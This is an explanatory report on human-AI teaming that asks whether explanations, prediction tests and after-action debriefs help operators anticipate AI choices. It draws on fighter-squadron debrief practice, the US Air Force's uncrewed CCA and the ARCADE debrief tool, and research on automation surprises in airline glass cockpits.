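# Explanations and debriefs in human-AI teams: can operators learn to anticipate an AI's choices?

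## What it means to anticipate an AI teammate

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose actions depend on each other in a shared task. This definition is close to the one in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies report written with military work in mind. A pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft and a programmer who hands work to a coding agent both belong to such teams. The operator is the person who works with, directs or supervises the AI during the task.

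Anticipating an AI teammate means predicting what it will do in a given situation. This matters because operators often have to act before they can see what the AI will do. One proposal for teaching this skill comes from military flying and treats the AI as a new member of the squadron. Operators would plan and brief with it, fly, and then hold a debrief (or after-action review), a structured discussion that compares the plan with what happened, finds causes and draws lessons. Much of that discussion would rely on explanations, meaning information in pictures, numbers or words about why the AI produced a decision. Proponents hope that operators will then predict the AI better, rely on it when they should and get better results. A study that measures only one of these outcomes doesn't establish the other two.

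### Why teams that can predict each other talk less

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why, which they use to predict what it will do next. According to *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), psychologists extended the idea to teams around 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate smoothly with almost no talk. They proposed that team members have a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task and of one another.

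Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, give the example of a relay race in which the incoming runner says one word, "stick", and the runner ahead reaches back for the baton. Strangers would need a sentence or two to arrange this. Shared routines also make silence informative. If a partner who always reacts to a certain danger is not reacting, the danger is probably absent. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025) divides wordless coordination into anticipation, where members predict each other's needs and actions, and dynamic adjustment, where they change their own behavior to fit.

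DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies of human teams and found that teams whose members had more similar mental models performed better. Across 1,363 teams, the correlation was 0.33 after correction for measurement error. This is a moderate link, corresponding to about a tenth of the variation in performance, and its direction is unclear because teams that do well may also come to think alike. The result is also hard to apply to AI because the meta-analysis measured how similar teammates' models were and excluded studies of whether the models were accurate. For someone working beside an AI, accuracy is what matters, and the AI may have no comparable model for theirs to resemble.

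Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that explanation is often one-sided, so that the person learns about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person. They also note that a shared mental model does not require everyone to know the same things. A statistician and a biologist can work well together if each understands how their knowledge differs well enough to coordinate. Likewise, an operator does not need to know everything inside the AI.

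Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, argue that people can plan their own actions in highly interdependent work only when they can accurately predict what others will do. They list mutual predictability among the basic requirements of joint activity, and a later National Academies report on civil aviation repeated the requirement almost word for word. Human teams achieve this predictability through long experience of working together or, where staff turnover is high, through fixed procedures.

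The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has objected that the word "teammate" promises more than designers can deliver, and prefers terms such as "supertool". The National Academies committee kept "teammate" because members of a team are interdependent. A soldier relies heavily on a helmet and a map but doesn't have to coordinate with them, because neither has a role of its own. The committee added that calling a person and an AI a team does not make them equal in authority or ability. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute, because an operator needs to know what an AI that acts on its own will do, whether it is called a teammate or a supertool.

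### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

In a hypothetical ambulance control room, an AI system chooses which vehicle to send to each call, and a dispatcher can override it. "Understanding the AI" could mean any of four things.

The operator may be able to describe how the AI works, explaining that it learned from past journeys and sends the vehicle with the shortest estimated drive. She may be able to predict its next choice, such as vehicle 7 for this address at this hour. She may know when it will be wrong, for example that it will choose poorly for calls across the river because its map lacks this morning's bridge closure. Or she may agree with its choice, meaning that she would have sent vehicle 7 herself.

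A person can have any of these without the others. The dispatcher can state the principle correctly without knowing which of twelve vehicles has the shortest estimate. After a year of working beside the AI, she might predict its choices reliably but be unable to explain how it makes them. She can predict that it will send vehicle 7 to a call across the river but see nothing wrong with that choice because she hasn't heard about the bridge. And she can know that river calls will go badly today without knowing which vehicle the AI will pick.

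Agreement causes the most trouble because an observer can mistake it for prediction. An operator who predicts the AI's choice by asking "what would I do?" will be right whenever the two choose alike and wrong whenever they differ, including every time the AI makes a mistake that she would not. People routinely predict human colleagues this way, often successfully, but according to Klein, Woods and colleagues, it does not usually work with machines.

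Research has not always separated these abilities. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, lists four areas that a shared mental model should cover: the task, the equipment, the team, and how team members interact. How the AI works falls under equipment and what it is good at falls under team, so teaching operators about one may teach them nothing about the other. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) write that researchers study users' beliefs about an AI through interviews, thinking aloud, rating scales, prediction tests and drawings, among other methods, and warn that the results are difficult to compare. Interviews mostly capture how users describe an AI, but operators usually get into difficulty because they predict its behavior wrongly. In an example from the proposal, a programmer wrongly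 believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to skip, and may end up sending confidential data to an outside company.

### Two tests of prediction

The direct way to measure how well people can anticipate an AI is to ask them to predict what it will do, then compare their predictions with what it does. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed judging explanations this way in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and two forms of this test are now standard.

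In a forward prediction test, a person sees an input and predicts what the AI will output. Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative. The person reads "The plot is nonsense and I would happily sit through it again" and predicts the label. If the program labels it negative, "negative" is the correct answer, even if the reviewer liked the film.

In a counterfactual prediction test, a person sees an input and the AI's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a language model answers a question and explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. If it is then asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, the sensible prediction is yes, because pigs are omnivores, even though that answer is silly. The prediction could still fail, since a model that does not class pigs as omnivores could answer no without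 contradicting its explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a harder task, in which the person must find a change that would flip the output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked for predictions on inputs that had already been edited, because that is easier to run with many people.

People can score well on both tests without knowing anything about the AI, because their own answers often agree with its answers. If an AI is 80% accurate, a person who knows every right answer can predict its output 80% of the time by assuming it is always right. Hase and Bansal balanced the test cases between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, which lowers that strategy's score to 50%. They also tested people on different examples from the ones explained, since some explanations give the output away, and measured each person's predictions before showing any explanations,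 so that they could see what the explanations added to simply seeing the model's behavior. Without such controls, a result is hard to interpret and may show little more than that people are good at the task itself.

A high score on a prediction test does not show that the operator knows when the AI will be wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) links these tests to the broader aim of understanding when a model is likely to be correct and where its limits lie. The link is reasonable, but to recognise an error in advance, the operator needs some idea of the right answer as well as the AI's answer, and the tests measure only how well the operator predicts the AI's answer.

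### The case for explanations and debriefs

The argument for explaining an AI to its operators, and for debriefing after working with it, is a chain of five claims:

1. Teams do better when their members can predict one another.
2. People can learn to predict an AI.
3. Explanations and reviews speed up that learning.
4. Operators who predict the AI better come to rely on it in a calibrated way, accepting its output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.
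5. Calibrated reliance improves the team's results.

The National Academies committee took a similar view, judging that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI systems alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. These conditions are necessary in the committee's opinion, but experiments are needed to test whether they are sufficient. Each claim in the chain can also be false even if the others are true.

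The evidence that predictability helps teams comes largely from teams of people. Whether people can learn to predict an AI depends on the AI, and more capable systems may be harder to predict. Klein, Woods and colleagues note that making agents more adaptable may also make them less predictable. An operator can spend months learning how a system behaves and then find that it has changed.

The usefulness of explanations depends a good deal on when they arrive. Another chapter of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) separates display transparency, which shows in real time what the AI is doing, from explainability, which gives the reasons afterwards. The committee thought that in fast operations people will decide mainly from the display, and explanations will mostly improve the mental model they bring to the next occasion. The report says some researchers want more real-time display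 because operators' mental models will go stale as systems learn. Others think operators under pressure have no attention to spare, so the information must come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefs. This second view is the best argument for including AI in debriefs.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) describes how a good user of a language model responds to an error, by guessing what information the system lacked and revising their mental model of it accordingly. A debrief would make this routine. It would help if the AI's explanations were faithful, meaning that they report what in fact determined its output or, in the looser phrasing of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), are consistent with the model's decision process. An unfaithful explanation may teach the operator a neat account of the AI's choices that fails in the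 next unusual case. Faithfulness isn't enough, though, since a complete record of a neural network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but useless to a dispatcher.

Explanations may also change how much operators rely on an AI without helping them predict its choices. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations increased trust even when they gave people no meaningful new information. The likely result is overreliance (accepting the AI's wrong outputs) rather than underreliance (rejecting its correct ones). Even an operator who foresees an error may lack the time or authority to act, in which case better prediction doesn't change the outcome.

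### What calibrated reliance is worth

An example shows how much a team's accuracy depends on overriding the right cases. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and each of three operators, working alone, is right in 70% of any set of cases. Each operator overrides the AI 20 times, replacing its answer with their own.

| Outputs the operator overrides | AI's answers kept and right | Operator's own answers right | Total right |
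|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's 20 errors | 80 | 14 | 94 |
| 10 errors and 10 correct outputs | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| 20 cases at random (on average 4 errors, 16 correct) | 64 | 14 | 78 |

Team performance compares what the human and AI achieve together with what each achieves alone. By that measure, the first operator adds 14 correct answers to the AI's 80, the second adds 4, and the third makes the team worse than the AI alone. All three disagreed with the AI equally often, so a study that recorded only how often they disagreed could not distinguish them. The third outcome is plausible. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, particularly in decision-making tasks.

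The general rule follows from two quantities. Each error the operator overrides gains 0.7 of a correct answer on average, because the AI would have scored nothing and the operator is right 70% of the time. Each correct output the operator overrides loses 0.3. With *e* errors and *c* correct outputs overridden, the team gets

80 + 0.7*e* − 0.3*c*

cases right. Overriding therefore pays only if more than 30% of the overridden outputs are errors. The AI errs in 20% of cases, so overriding blindly falls short. But the operator does not need to be anywhere near perfect: 7 errors among 20 overrides is already enough to come out slightly ahead.

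It is generous to assume that the operator is right in 70% of *any* set of cases, since cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too. Suppose the operator is still right in 70 of the 100 cases overall, but in only 6 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. Spotting every AI error then brings the team to 86 correct cases instead of 94. If the operator would also have failed on all 20, spotting them adds nothing unless the operator can ask someone else.

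## How fighter squadrons debrief, and how they plan to debrief uncrewed aircraft

Fighter squadrons plan, brief, fly and debrief every mission, then use the lessons to plan the next one. The proposal to make an AI a member of the squadron uses the same cycle, and the US Air Force is already building tools to debrief uncrewed jets alongside the pilots who fly with them.

### From the brief to the lesson

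Pilots later compare the flight with the plan set out in the brief. The leader goes through the objectives and then the whole mission in order, from the start time and meeting point to the attack and the trip home. The leader also covers contingencies, which are foreseeable problems and the agreed response to each. Mike Benitez, who used to fly in the two-seat F-15E, says in the Mitchell Institute's September 2025 podcast episode *CCA and Pilots* that a brief usually lasts 60 to 65 minutes. That is too short to cover everything, so squadrons also rely on written standards. If the leader doesn't mention something, everyone does it the standard way.

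After landing, pilots spend about an hour stowing gear, finishing paperwork and preparing the debrief (Roth and Gogalniceanu, 2026, *The Fighter Pilot Debrief*). They choose a question and a time limit, for example two hours to find out why an attack failed. Then they gather the raw data: who was where, who said what on which radio frequency, and who fired which weapon and when.

Nobody saw the whole flight, so the group has to reconstruct it before judging it. Each aircraft was in a different place, with different radio traffic and sensor readings. Ray O'Mara, a former F-15 pilot now at the Mitchell Institute, remembers doing this with film and chalkboards. Benitez remembers the switch from tapes that captured two cockpit screens to a digital system that captured eight, or 32 across four aircraft. Debriefs became more efficient after the switch, although people had expected them to take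 longer, because instructors knew which screen to open at which moment.

Once the pilots agree on what happened, they compare it with the plan. If the team followed the plan and still failed, the plan was bad. If the team departed from the plan, O'Mara first asks whether the departure was appropriate. A pilot who abandoned the plan because the situation had changed may have done the right thing, and then the lesson is for whoever writes the next brief.

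If the departure was a mistake, the pilots look for its source. Roth and Gogalniceanu give three possibilities. In an input error, the pilot misperceived the situation. In a decision error, the pilot perceived it correctly but chose the wrong action. In an output error, the pilot perceived and chose correctly but didn't carry out the action as intended. Air Force pilots often call these errors perception, decision and action.

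Suppose a wingman should have turned towards an enemy approaching from the left but flew straight on. He may not have known about the enemy because his radar was pointing elsewhere. He may have seen it and assumed that the leader would deal with it. Or he may have meant to turn but been too slow with the controls. These mistakes look much the same from another cockpit, but the first calls for a better radar routine, the second for a clearer division of roles, and the third for more handling practice. If the debrief established only that he failed to turn, the squadron would not know which remedy to choose.

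Causes can also come well before their effects. Benitez describes debriefs in which an aircraft was lost, or ran out of missiles, because of something that happened five and a half minutes earlier and combined with four other conditions. Tracing such a chain in front of a couple of hundred people takes an experienced instructor and a lot of time. Roth and Gogalniceanu write that pilots may spend half an hour on a one-minute fight, reviewing it four to six seconds at a time, so a day with eight to ten fights can lead to a five-hour debrief. They advise tired teams to settle for two or three big lessons.

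A lesson covers how to recognise a similar situation and what to do differently. Squadrons record these lessons and review them before and after later phases of training. By the end of a debrief, everyone should also know how the others perceived the fight and why they departed from the plan. The AI proposal is meant to produce this kind of knowledge of how teammates decide, but for pilots it is a by-product. O'Mara says the main goal of a debrief is better performance next time, and a squadron could achieve that without its members getting better at predicting each other.

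### What debriefs do for human teams

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples from 31 studies. To count as a debrief, a session had to have participants work things out for themselves, aim at improvement rather than appraisal, discuss specific events and use more than one source of information. The average session lasted 18 minutes, much shorter than a five-hour debrief. Of the 46 samples, 28 came from medicine.

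They measured the benefit as *d*, the difference between average performance with and without a debrief, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). Overall, *d* was 0.67. Three studies reported much larger effects, with *d* between 2.83 and 4.71, so Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also calculated the results without those studies.

| Type of debrief or measure | Samples | *d*, all studies | *d*, without the three outliers |
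|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debrief about teamwork, team performance measured | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debrief about teamwork, individual performance measured | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With video or other multimedia aids | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
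| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real tasks | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the overall result as a 25% improvement. Their percentages match a conversion from *d* to percentile ranks on a bell curve. The average person or team with a debrief would rank at about the 75th percentile of those without one, 25 points above the middle. The 25% does not mean that people or teams with a debrief hit 25% more targets.

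Even without the outliers, debriefs have a large effect for such an inexpensive practice. The advice on how to debrief has weaker support. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli conclude that debriefs work best when the participants, the topic and the measure are all at the same level, as when a whole team discusses teamwork and is then scored as a team. But most of that advantage comes from the outliers. Without them, the effect size for these debriefs falls from 1.20 to 0.55, compared with 0.41 for other debriefs. The case for using a facilitator depends on a comparison with only two samples that lacked one. Many of the studies also did not assign people to debriefs at random, so better teams may simply have had more debriefs, although the similar results from different study designs make this less likely.

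Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an overall *d* of 0.79. They used a broader set of outcomes, including attitudes, knowledge and teamwork as well as task performance, so the higher figure doesn't mean that debriefs had become more effective. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a 2021 summary for US child-welfare agencies, reports that they found reviews worked particularly well with objective records of the event, such as video. Teams did better when they led their own reviews, and individuals did better with an expert. The degree of structure made little difference.

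Some of this conflicts with the earlier meta-analysis, in which recordings added almost nothing and facilitators seemed to help. Australian Catholic University rates Keiser and Arthur's work as fairly low quality, because they did not analyse how much results varied between studies and their checks for publication bias gave mixed results. It is reasonable to believe that debriefs help people perform better, but the finer findings are too uncertain to base the design of a debrief for aircraft software on.

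Neither meta-analysis reports whether debriefs taught teammates to predict one another. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli looked only at performance, and they leave open whether debriefs work by building shared mental models or in some other way, such as by clarifying goals. If they work by clarifying goals, a debrief could improve a human-AI team's performance without making the operator any better at anticipating the AI.

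### Putting an uncrewed aircraft in the debrief

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, is an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force wants to fight alongside its crewed fighters. General Atomics and Anduril have each built a prototype. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of acquiring the aircraft, said at AFA's February 2026 panel *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* that the software has two parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy handles the tactics that a pilot would otherwise supply. The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft, and Collins and Shield AI have supplied competing versions.

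Testing has moved quickly, though the Air Force has not yet fielded any Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In October, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that a fighter pilot had given high-level directives to Anduril's aircraft from the air. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) described a flight in which Shield AI's software flew several of the aircraft together and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. In December, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quoted Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey's warning that the mental load on operators is already overwhelming. His warning strengthens the case for leaving explanations to the debrief.

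Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which works out how squadrons should use the aircraft. He told the AFA panel that software engineers had been reviewing code and results after demonstrations, and that his unit soon realized this would not work for a pilots' debrief. He explained that when debriefing a human wingman, a pilot picks a moment, asks why the wingman did what he did, and keeps asking why until they find the error in perception, decision or execution.

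Each answer in such an exchange determines the next question, and a debrief may contain dozens of them. Code is a poor source of answers because it specifies what the software could do in any situation, whereas the pilots want to know which part was running at a particular second and with what information. Jensen wants to ask a large language model what the software did at that time and place, and why.

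O'Mara also doesn't want pilots to have to analyze the software themselves, because flying is hard enough. He compares the problem to planning missions for the F-117, a single-seat stealth jet. That planning was so intricate that squadrons brought in electronic warfare officers to do it. Benitez expects the CCA to need a similar specialist, at least at first. This support representative would sit in the debrief and answer the pilots' questions as if he were the aircraft, using its data.

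Benitez now works for Shield AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He argues that the pilots' scheme needs little change, because engineers already divide mission autonomy into perception, cognition and action. O'Mara would also ask the same questions about a machine as about a pilot. When a pilot departs from the plan, he wants to know whether the pilot misunderstood, lacked information or had never trained for the situation.

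Shield AI is experimenting with a tool that sits between raw engineering logs and an ordinary debriefing display. For a formation of four CCAs, it can show whether and when aircraft three received a piece of information from aircraft one. It can then display the behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that selects what the aircraft does next, and show where the software jumped from one branch to another.

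An aircraft's records may well be better evidence of what it perceived and did than a wingman's memory would be. Engineers can check whether a radar contact reached the software, while a tired pilot has to remember whether he noticed it. Decisions are harder to explain from records. If engineers wrote the behaviour tree by hand, the rule that selected a branch is a usable reason for what the aircraft did next. But Benitez says that Shield AI also uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and error, "where it makes sense". For a learned choice, the records may show the inputs and outputs but nothing readable in between. Pilots could then get a good explanation for one of an aircraft's decisions and none for another on the same flight.

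### A language model that answers for the aircraft

Cao (2024) describes an earlier system, Debrief, that stored an agent's internal state throughout a mission and used it afterwards to explain particular decisions. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works for the US military, has added a language model to this approach so that people can ask questions in ordinary English.

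*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes an after-action explanation tool built around the video game Minecraft. A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house to a set specification. In one version, the agent follows a five-phase decision tree and enters a new phase whenever the house reaches a certain percentage of completion. It can collect materials and make tools but can't place blocks, so it needs the person to do that. While they play, the system logs each change in position, inventory and activity, along with the agent's current phase and its place in the tree.

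Afterwards the person watches two synchronised videos, one from each player's point of view, with a timeline that marks the agent's decision points. The person can pause anywhere and type a question. The tool sends the question to the language model GPT-4, along with the event log, the current video time, and a document that describes the mission and how the agent works. GPT-4 answers from this text without seeing the video.

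In an example from the paper, the agent keeps chopping wood after the person has collected enough for the whole house. The person asks which phase the agent was in. The log records the phase, and the mission document can explain what the agent does in it. The person might then expect the same behaviour in the next game and leave the wood to the agent. A debrief should teach this kind of anticipation, though a five-phase decision tree is much easier to learn than air combat software.

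The tool came out of Lincoln Laboratory's SMMAAL programme (Shared Mental Model Alignment via After-Action expLanations). Hosea Siu and Rohan Paleja started it after contact with an Air Force drone unit showed them how much pilots rely on debriefs. The laboratory has since adapted the algorithm for the CCA under the name ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine). ARCADE takes in the pre-mission information and the flight data, and pilots question it as if it were the uncrewed aircraft's pilot. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the project, presents it mainly as a way to save time, because pilots could find the same information in the raw data. Jensen's unit received a prototype for testing in early July 2026.

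There appears to be no published user study of either tool, and so no evidence that either helps pilots predict the aircraft. The laboratory says user feedback will shape the next version of ARCADE but has given no test results. Gu and colleagues only propose an experiment. People would play three rounds, with or without the tool after each, and try to identify faults the researchers had introduced into the agent's perception, decisions or actions. The researchers would also measure how well and how smoothly the team worked. This would be a good test of diagnosis, but to test anticipation they would need to add something like a forward prediction test, such as pausing a recording of a new game and asking people what the agent will do next.

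The Air Force reports that pilots come to rely on the software. According to Helfrich, the pilots who helped develop the control tablet at first wanted to see all the information and control every detail. After watching the software work hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broader instructions. Repetition brought about this change, without any tool for explaining the software. Helfrich did not say whether anyone had checked that the pilots' reliance matched how reliable the software was.

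### Where the comparison with a wingman breaks down

A human wingman who learns in a debrief that he was looking the wrong way can correct this the next morning, but an uncrewed aircraft will repeat a mistake until someone changes its software. In the process Benitez describes, the support representative would send the flight data to a laboratory, where developers would adjust the software. They would then have to show again that they built it correctly, that it does the right job and that it is acceptable to its users. A new version might come out every three or six weeks. Jensen would like to debrief a problem one day and fly with the fix the next morning, but concedes that this "might be a little ways off".

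Software has one big advantage over a human wingman, because a correction can reach every aircraft in the fleet, while a wingman's lesson reaches only the people at the debrief and anyone who reads the notes.

In the weeks before the software is corrected, only the people on the team can learn from the debrief, and the most useful thing they can learn is that the aircraft will repeat its mistake. Anticipation therefore matters more than it does among human pilots. It may also be easier, because pilots can plan around a mistake they know is coming, whereas they can't be sure whether a human colleague will repeat one after being criticized for it.

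Each update makes some of that knowledge out of date. O'Mara used to tour squadrons to explain new radar software, which came out at most once a year. A three-week cycle would mean about 17 updates a year, each with changes for every pilot to learn, and he warns that improving the aircraft could leave the team as a whole worse off. The software in control can also change between updates. Helfrich told the AFA panel that a test aircraft had switched from one mission autonomy program to another in mid-flight. A pilot who had learned to predict one of them would need to know which was in control.

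ARCADE's language model raises a different problem, because it is not the program that flew the aircraft. Wingmen explain their own turns, but the model works from records of what another program did. If those records include the rule that triggered a turn, the model can report it. If they contain only the aircraft's position, its sensor readings and the turn itself, the model may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. A language model's explanation of its own answers can also be unfaithful, but in that case the same system produced both.

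Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which language models explained a robot's behaviour from its logs. One had serious problems with accuracy. In the other, a user study found the explanations clear and easy to understand but not consistently accurate. In a debrief, a clear but inaccurate explanation could lead people to draw the wrong lesson. Andrew Heier, who leads the ARCADE project, acknowledges that hallucinations (fluent but false statements by a language model) also affect his system, and adds that commercial models don't use the language of Air Force pilots. The laboratory reports that its team has made advances on these problems but doesn't describe them.

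Human wingmen misremember things, so squadrons check what people say against the recordings. The same check would catch some of a language model's errors, particularly if every answer came with the log entries it was based on. It would work well for questions like "did the aircraft detect the missile?" and less well for "why did it turn left?", because a false reason can still fit the recording.

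Even an accurate account of the logs covers only one flight. To anticipate the aircraft, a pilot needs to know what it would have done if the enemy had been higher or the fuel lower. The logs don't record this, so a language model working from the logs alone would be guessing. The dependable way to find out is to run the flying software again in a simulator with those conditions changed.

Heather Penney, who hosted the Mitchell Institute's discussion, worries that pilots may lose some of their skill at recognising situations in the air if a tool reconstructs their fights for them and marks the points of interest. The Air Force trains them to reconstruct a fight and work out its causes, and she thinks they learn to recognise the same situation in the air by doing the reconstruction themselves. She isn't against such tools. An earlier computer system sped up her own debriefs, but her instructors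 still taught pilots to draw the manoeuvres by hand.

O'Mara replied that evidence should decide the matter. He said a long-standing practice may not be what made a squadron's pilots good, and that people often learn unexpected things from new tools. He had seen the same resistance to recording pods, from colleagues who thought pilots couldn't understand a fight unless they could draw it. He conceded that there might be some truth in that, but said that reconstructing a fight by hand takes hours, and by the time a group reaches the important part of the debrief, its members are too hungry and tired to learn well.

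Existing research gives some support to both O'Mara and Penney. Keiser and Arthur's finding that objective records help supports O'Mara. Penney gets some support from Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, who counted a session as a debrief only if the participants did some of the analysis themselves, and excluded sessions in which people were simply told how to improve. The average benefit they found is therefore not evidence that a debrief works when ARCADE does most of the analysis. Benitez complained in the same discussion that the Air Force had overhauled pilot training without a control group and so could not tell what the changes had achieved. The Air Force could avoid the same problem with ARCADE by giving the tool to some crews and not others, then asking both groups to predict what the aircraft will do on a flight that neither has seen.

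## Cockpit automation that surprised its pilots, and displays that show a machine's reasoning

Airline pilots have reported being surprised by their automation since the 1980s, when airlines began flying "glass cockpits" with computer screens in place of many dials. This automation ought to be much easier to anticipate than an uncrewed fighter, because engineers wrote its rules by hand, manuals describe them, and pilots train on simulators before using it for thousands of hours. The pilots' experience is therefore a good test of whether training and practice alone teach an operator what a machine will do next.

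### How a mode changes without a command

The flight management system is a set of computers that can steer an aircraft along a programmed route from shortly after take-off to landing. Pilots can type a whole flight path on a keyboard, or dial a single target, such as an altitude or heading, into a panel.

A mode is a setting that determines which targets the system pursues and how it uses the controls to reach them. Suppose a pilot in a Boeing 737 selects vertical speed mode and sets a climb rate of 3,000 feet a minute. The autopilot holds that rate, but if the climb is too steep for the available thrust, the aircraft slows down. Eventually the system switches itself to level change mode, which protects the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. The rate of climb may then change sharply, even though the pilot has pressed nothing.

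A pilot can also change the mode by accident. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how this contributed to the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. In an "open descent", the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. Pilots could start one by selecting a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But when the aircraft was levelling off within 200 feet of its target altitude, selecting a lower altitude alone was enough. The pilot apparently didn't realise the aircraft was that close. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

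### What trained pilots failed to predict

For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. Among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand.

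Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and got similar ratings. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, so pilots with complaints may be overrepresented. The incidents they described are more useful than the ratings. Pilots gave 38 reports of confusion about how the system calculates a climb or descent, and 28 of mode changes they had not commanded. Another 54 reports concerned data entries that the system rejected, largely because the airline was flying three slightly different versions of the software. Although the system was well documented, these differences meant that what a pilot had learned on one aircraft could be wrong on another.

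Surveys can't reveal gaps in their knowledge that pilots don't know they have, so Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. During quiet stretches, the researchers asked the pilots what the system would do next, which amounts to a forward prediction test.

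One question was how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the throttles towards take-off thrust and pushes them forward again if a pilot pulls them back by hand, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was simply standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

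| What the researchers asked | Pilots who answered fully, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Which two main mode indications appear during the take-off roll | 5 |
| At what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft down | 3 |
| How the system holds its speed on a calculated descent path | 9 |

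Fewer than six of the same pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. They could operate the system well in routine flight but couldn't predict what it would do in unusual situations. Some of the gaps in their knowledge could be dangerous. Seven pilots didn't know any way to leave the approach mode, which they might have to do immediately if air traffic control ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft.

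Surprises in everyday flying are less alarming. *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots by de Boer and Hurts, found about three per pilot per year. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a further analysis of the survey, gives a median of 28 flights a month, which works out at roughly one surprise in 110 flights. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. Most respondents had noticed the surprise themselves, but a survey like this cannot count mode changes that nobody noticed.

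Poor anticipation therefore seems to do little harm when pilots have time to see what is happening and step in, but much more when the first wrong response uses up that time, as at Bangalore.

### Why training and experience left gaps

Much of the training taught pilots step-by-step procedures. Sarter and Woods watched ten crews over 15 training sessions and found that the crews learned the standard operations quickly. But a pilot who could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off might be unable to apply that knowledge to an abandoned take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but doesn't think of when it is needed.

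Ordinary flying then gives pilots little reason to learn more. They can stay with a few familiar modes and switch to the simpler panel if the programmed flight path becomes confusing. This is sensible, but they seldom use the rare modes and may never discover what they don't know. After the simulated flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The displays made it harder to learn from surprises. Pilots had to combine short mode labels, target numbers and a route map from different parts of the cockpit to work out what the system was doing. Near the end of the simulated flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Two indications vanished from the main display, and some pilots who were looking straight at it took several minutes to notice. A pilot who misses a change, or sees only its effect on the aircraft, can't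 easily learn the rule behind it.

Experience helped somewhat. In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward put some of Wiener's statements to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another airline and received 562 usable replies (*Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*). These pilots had a median of 2,570 hours on the aircraft, compared with 1,100 in Wiener's study. They still tended to agree that the automation surprised them, though slightly less than Wiener's pilots had. Those with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and fewer modes they did not understand.

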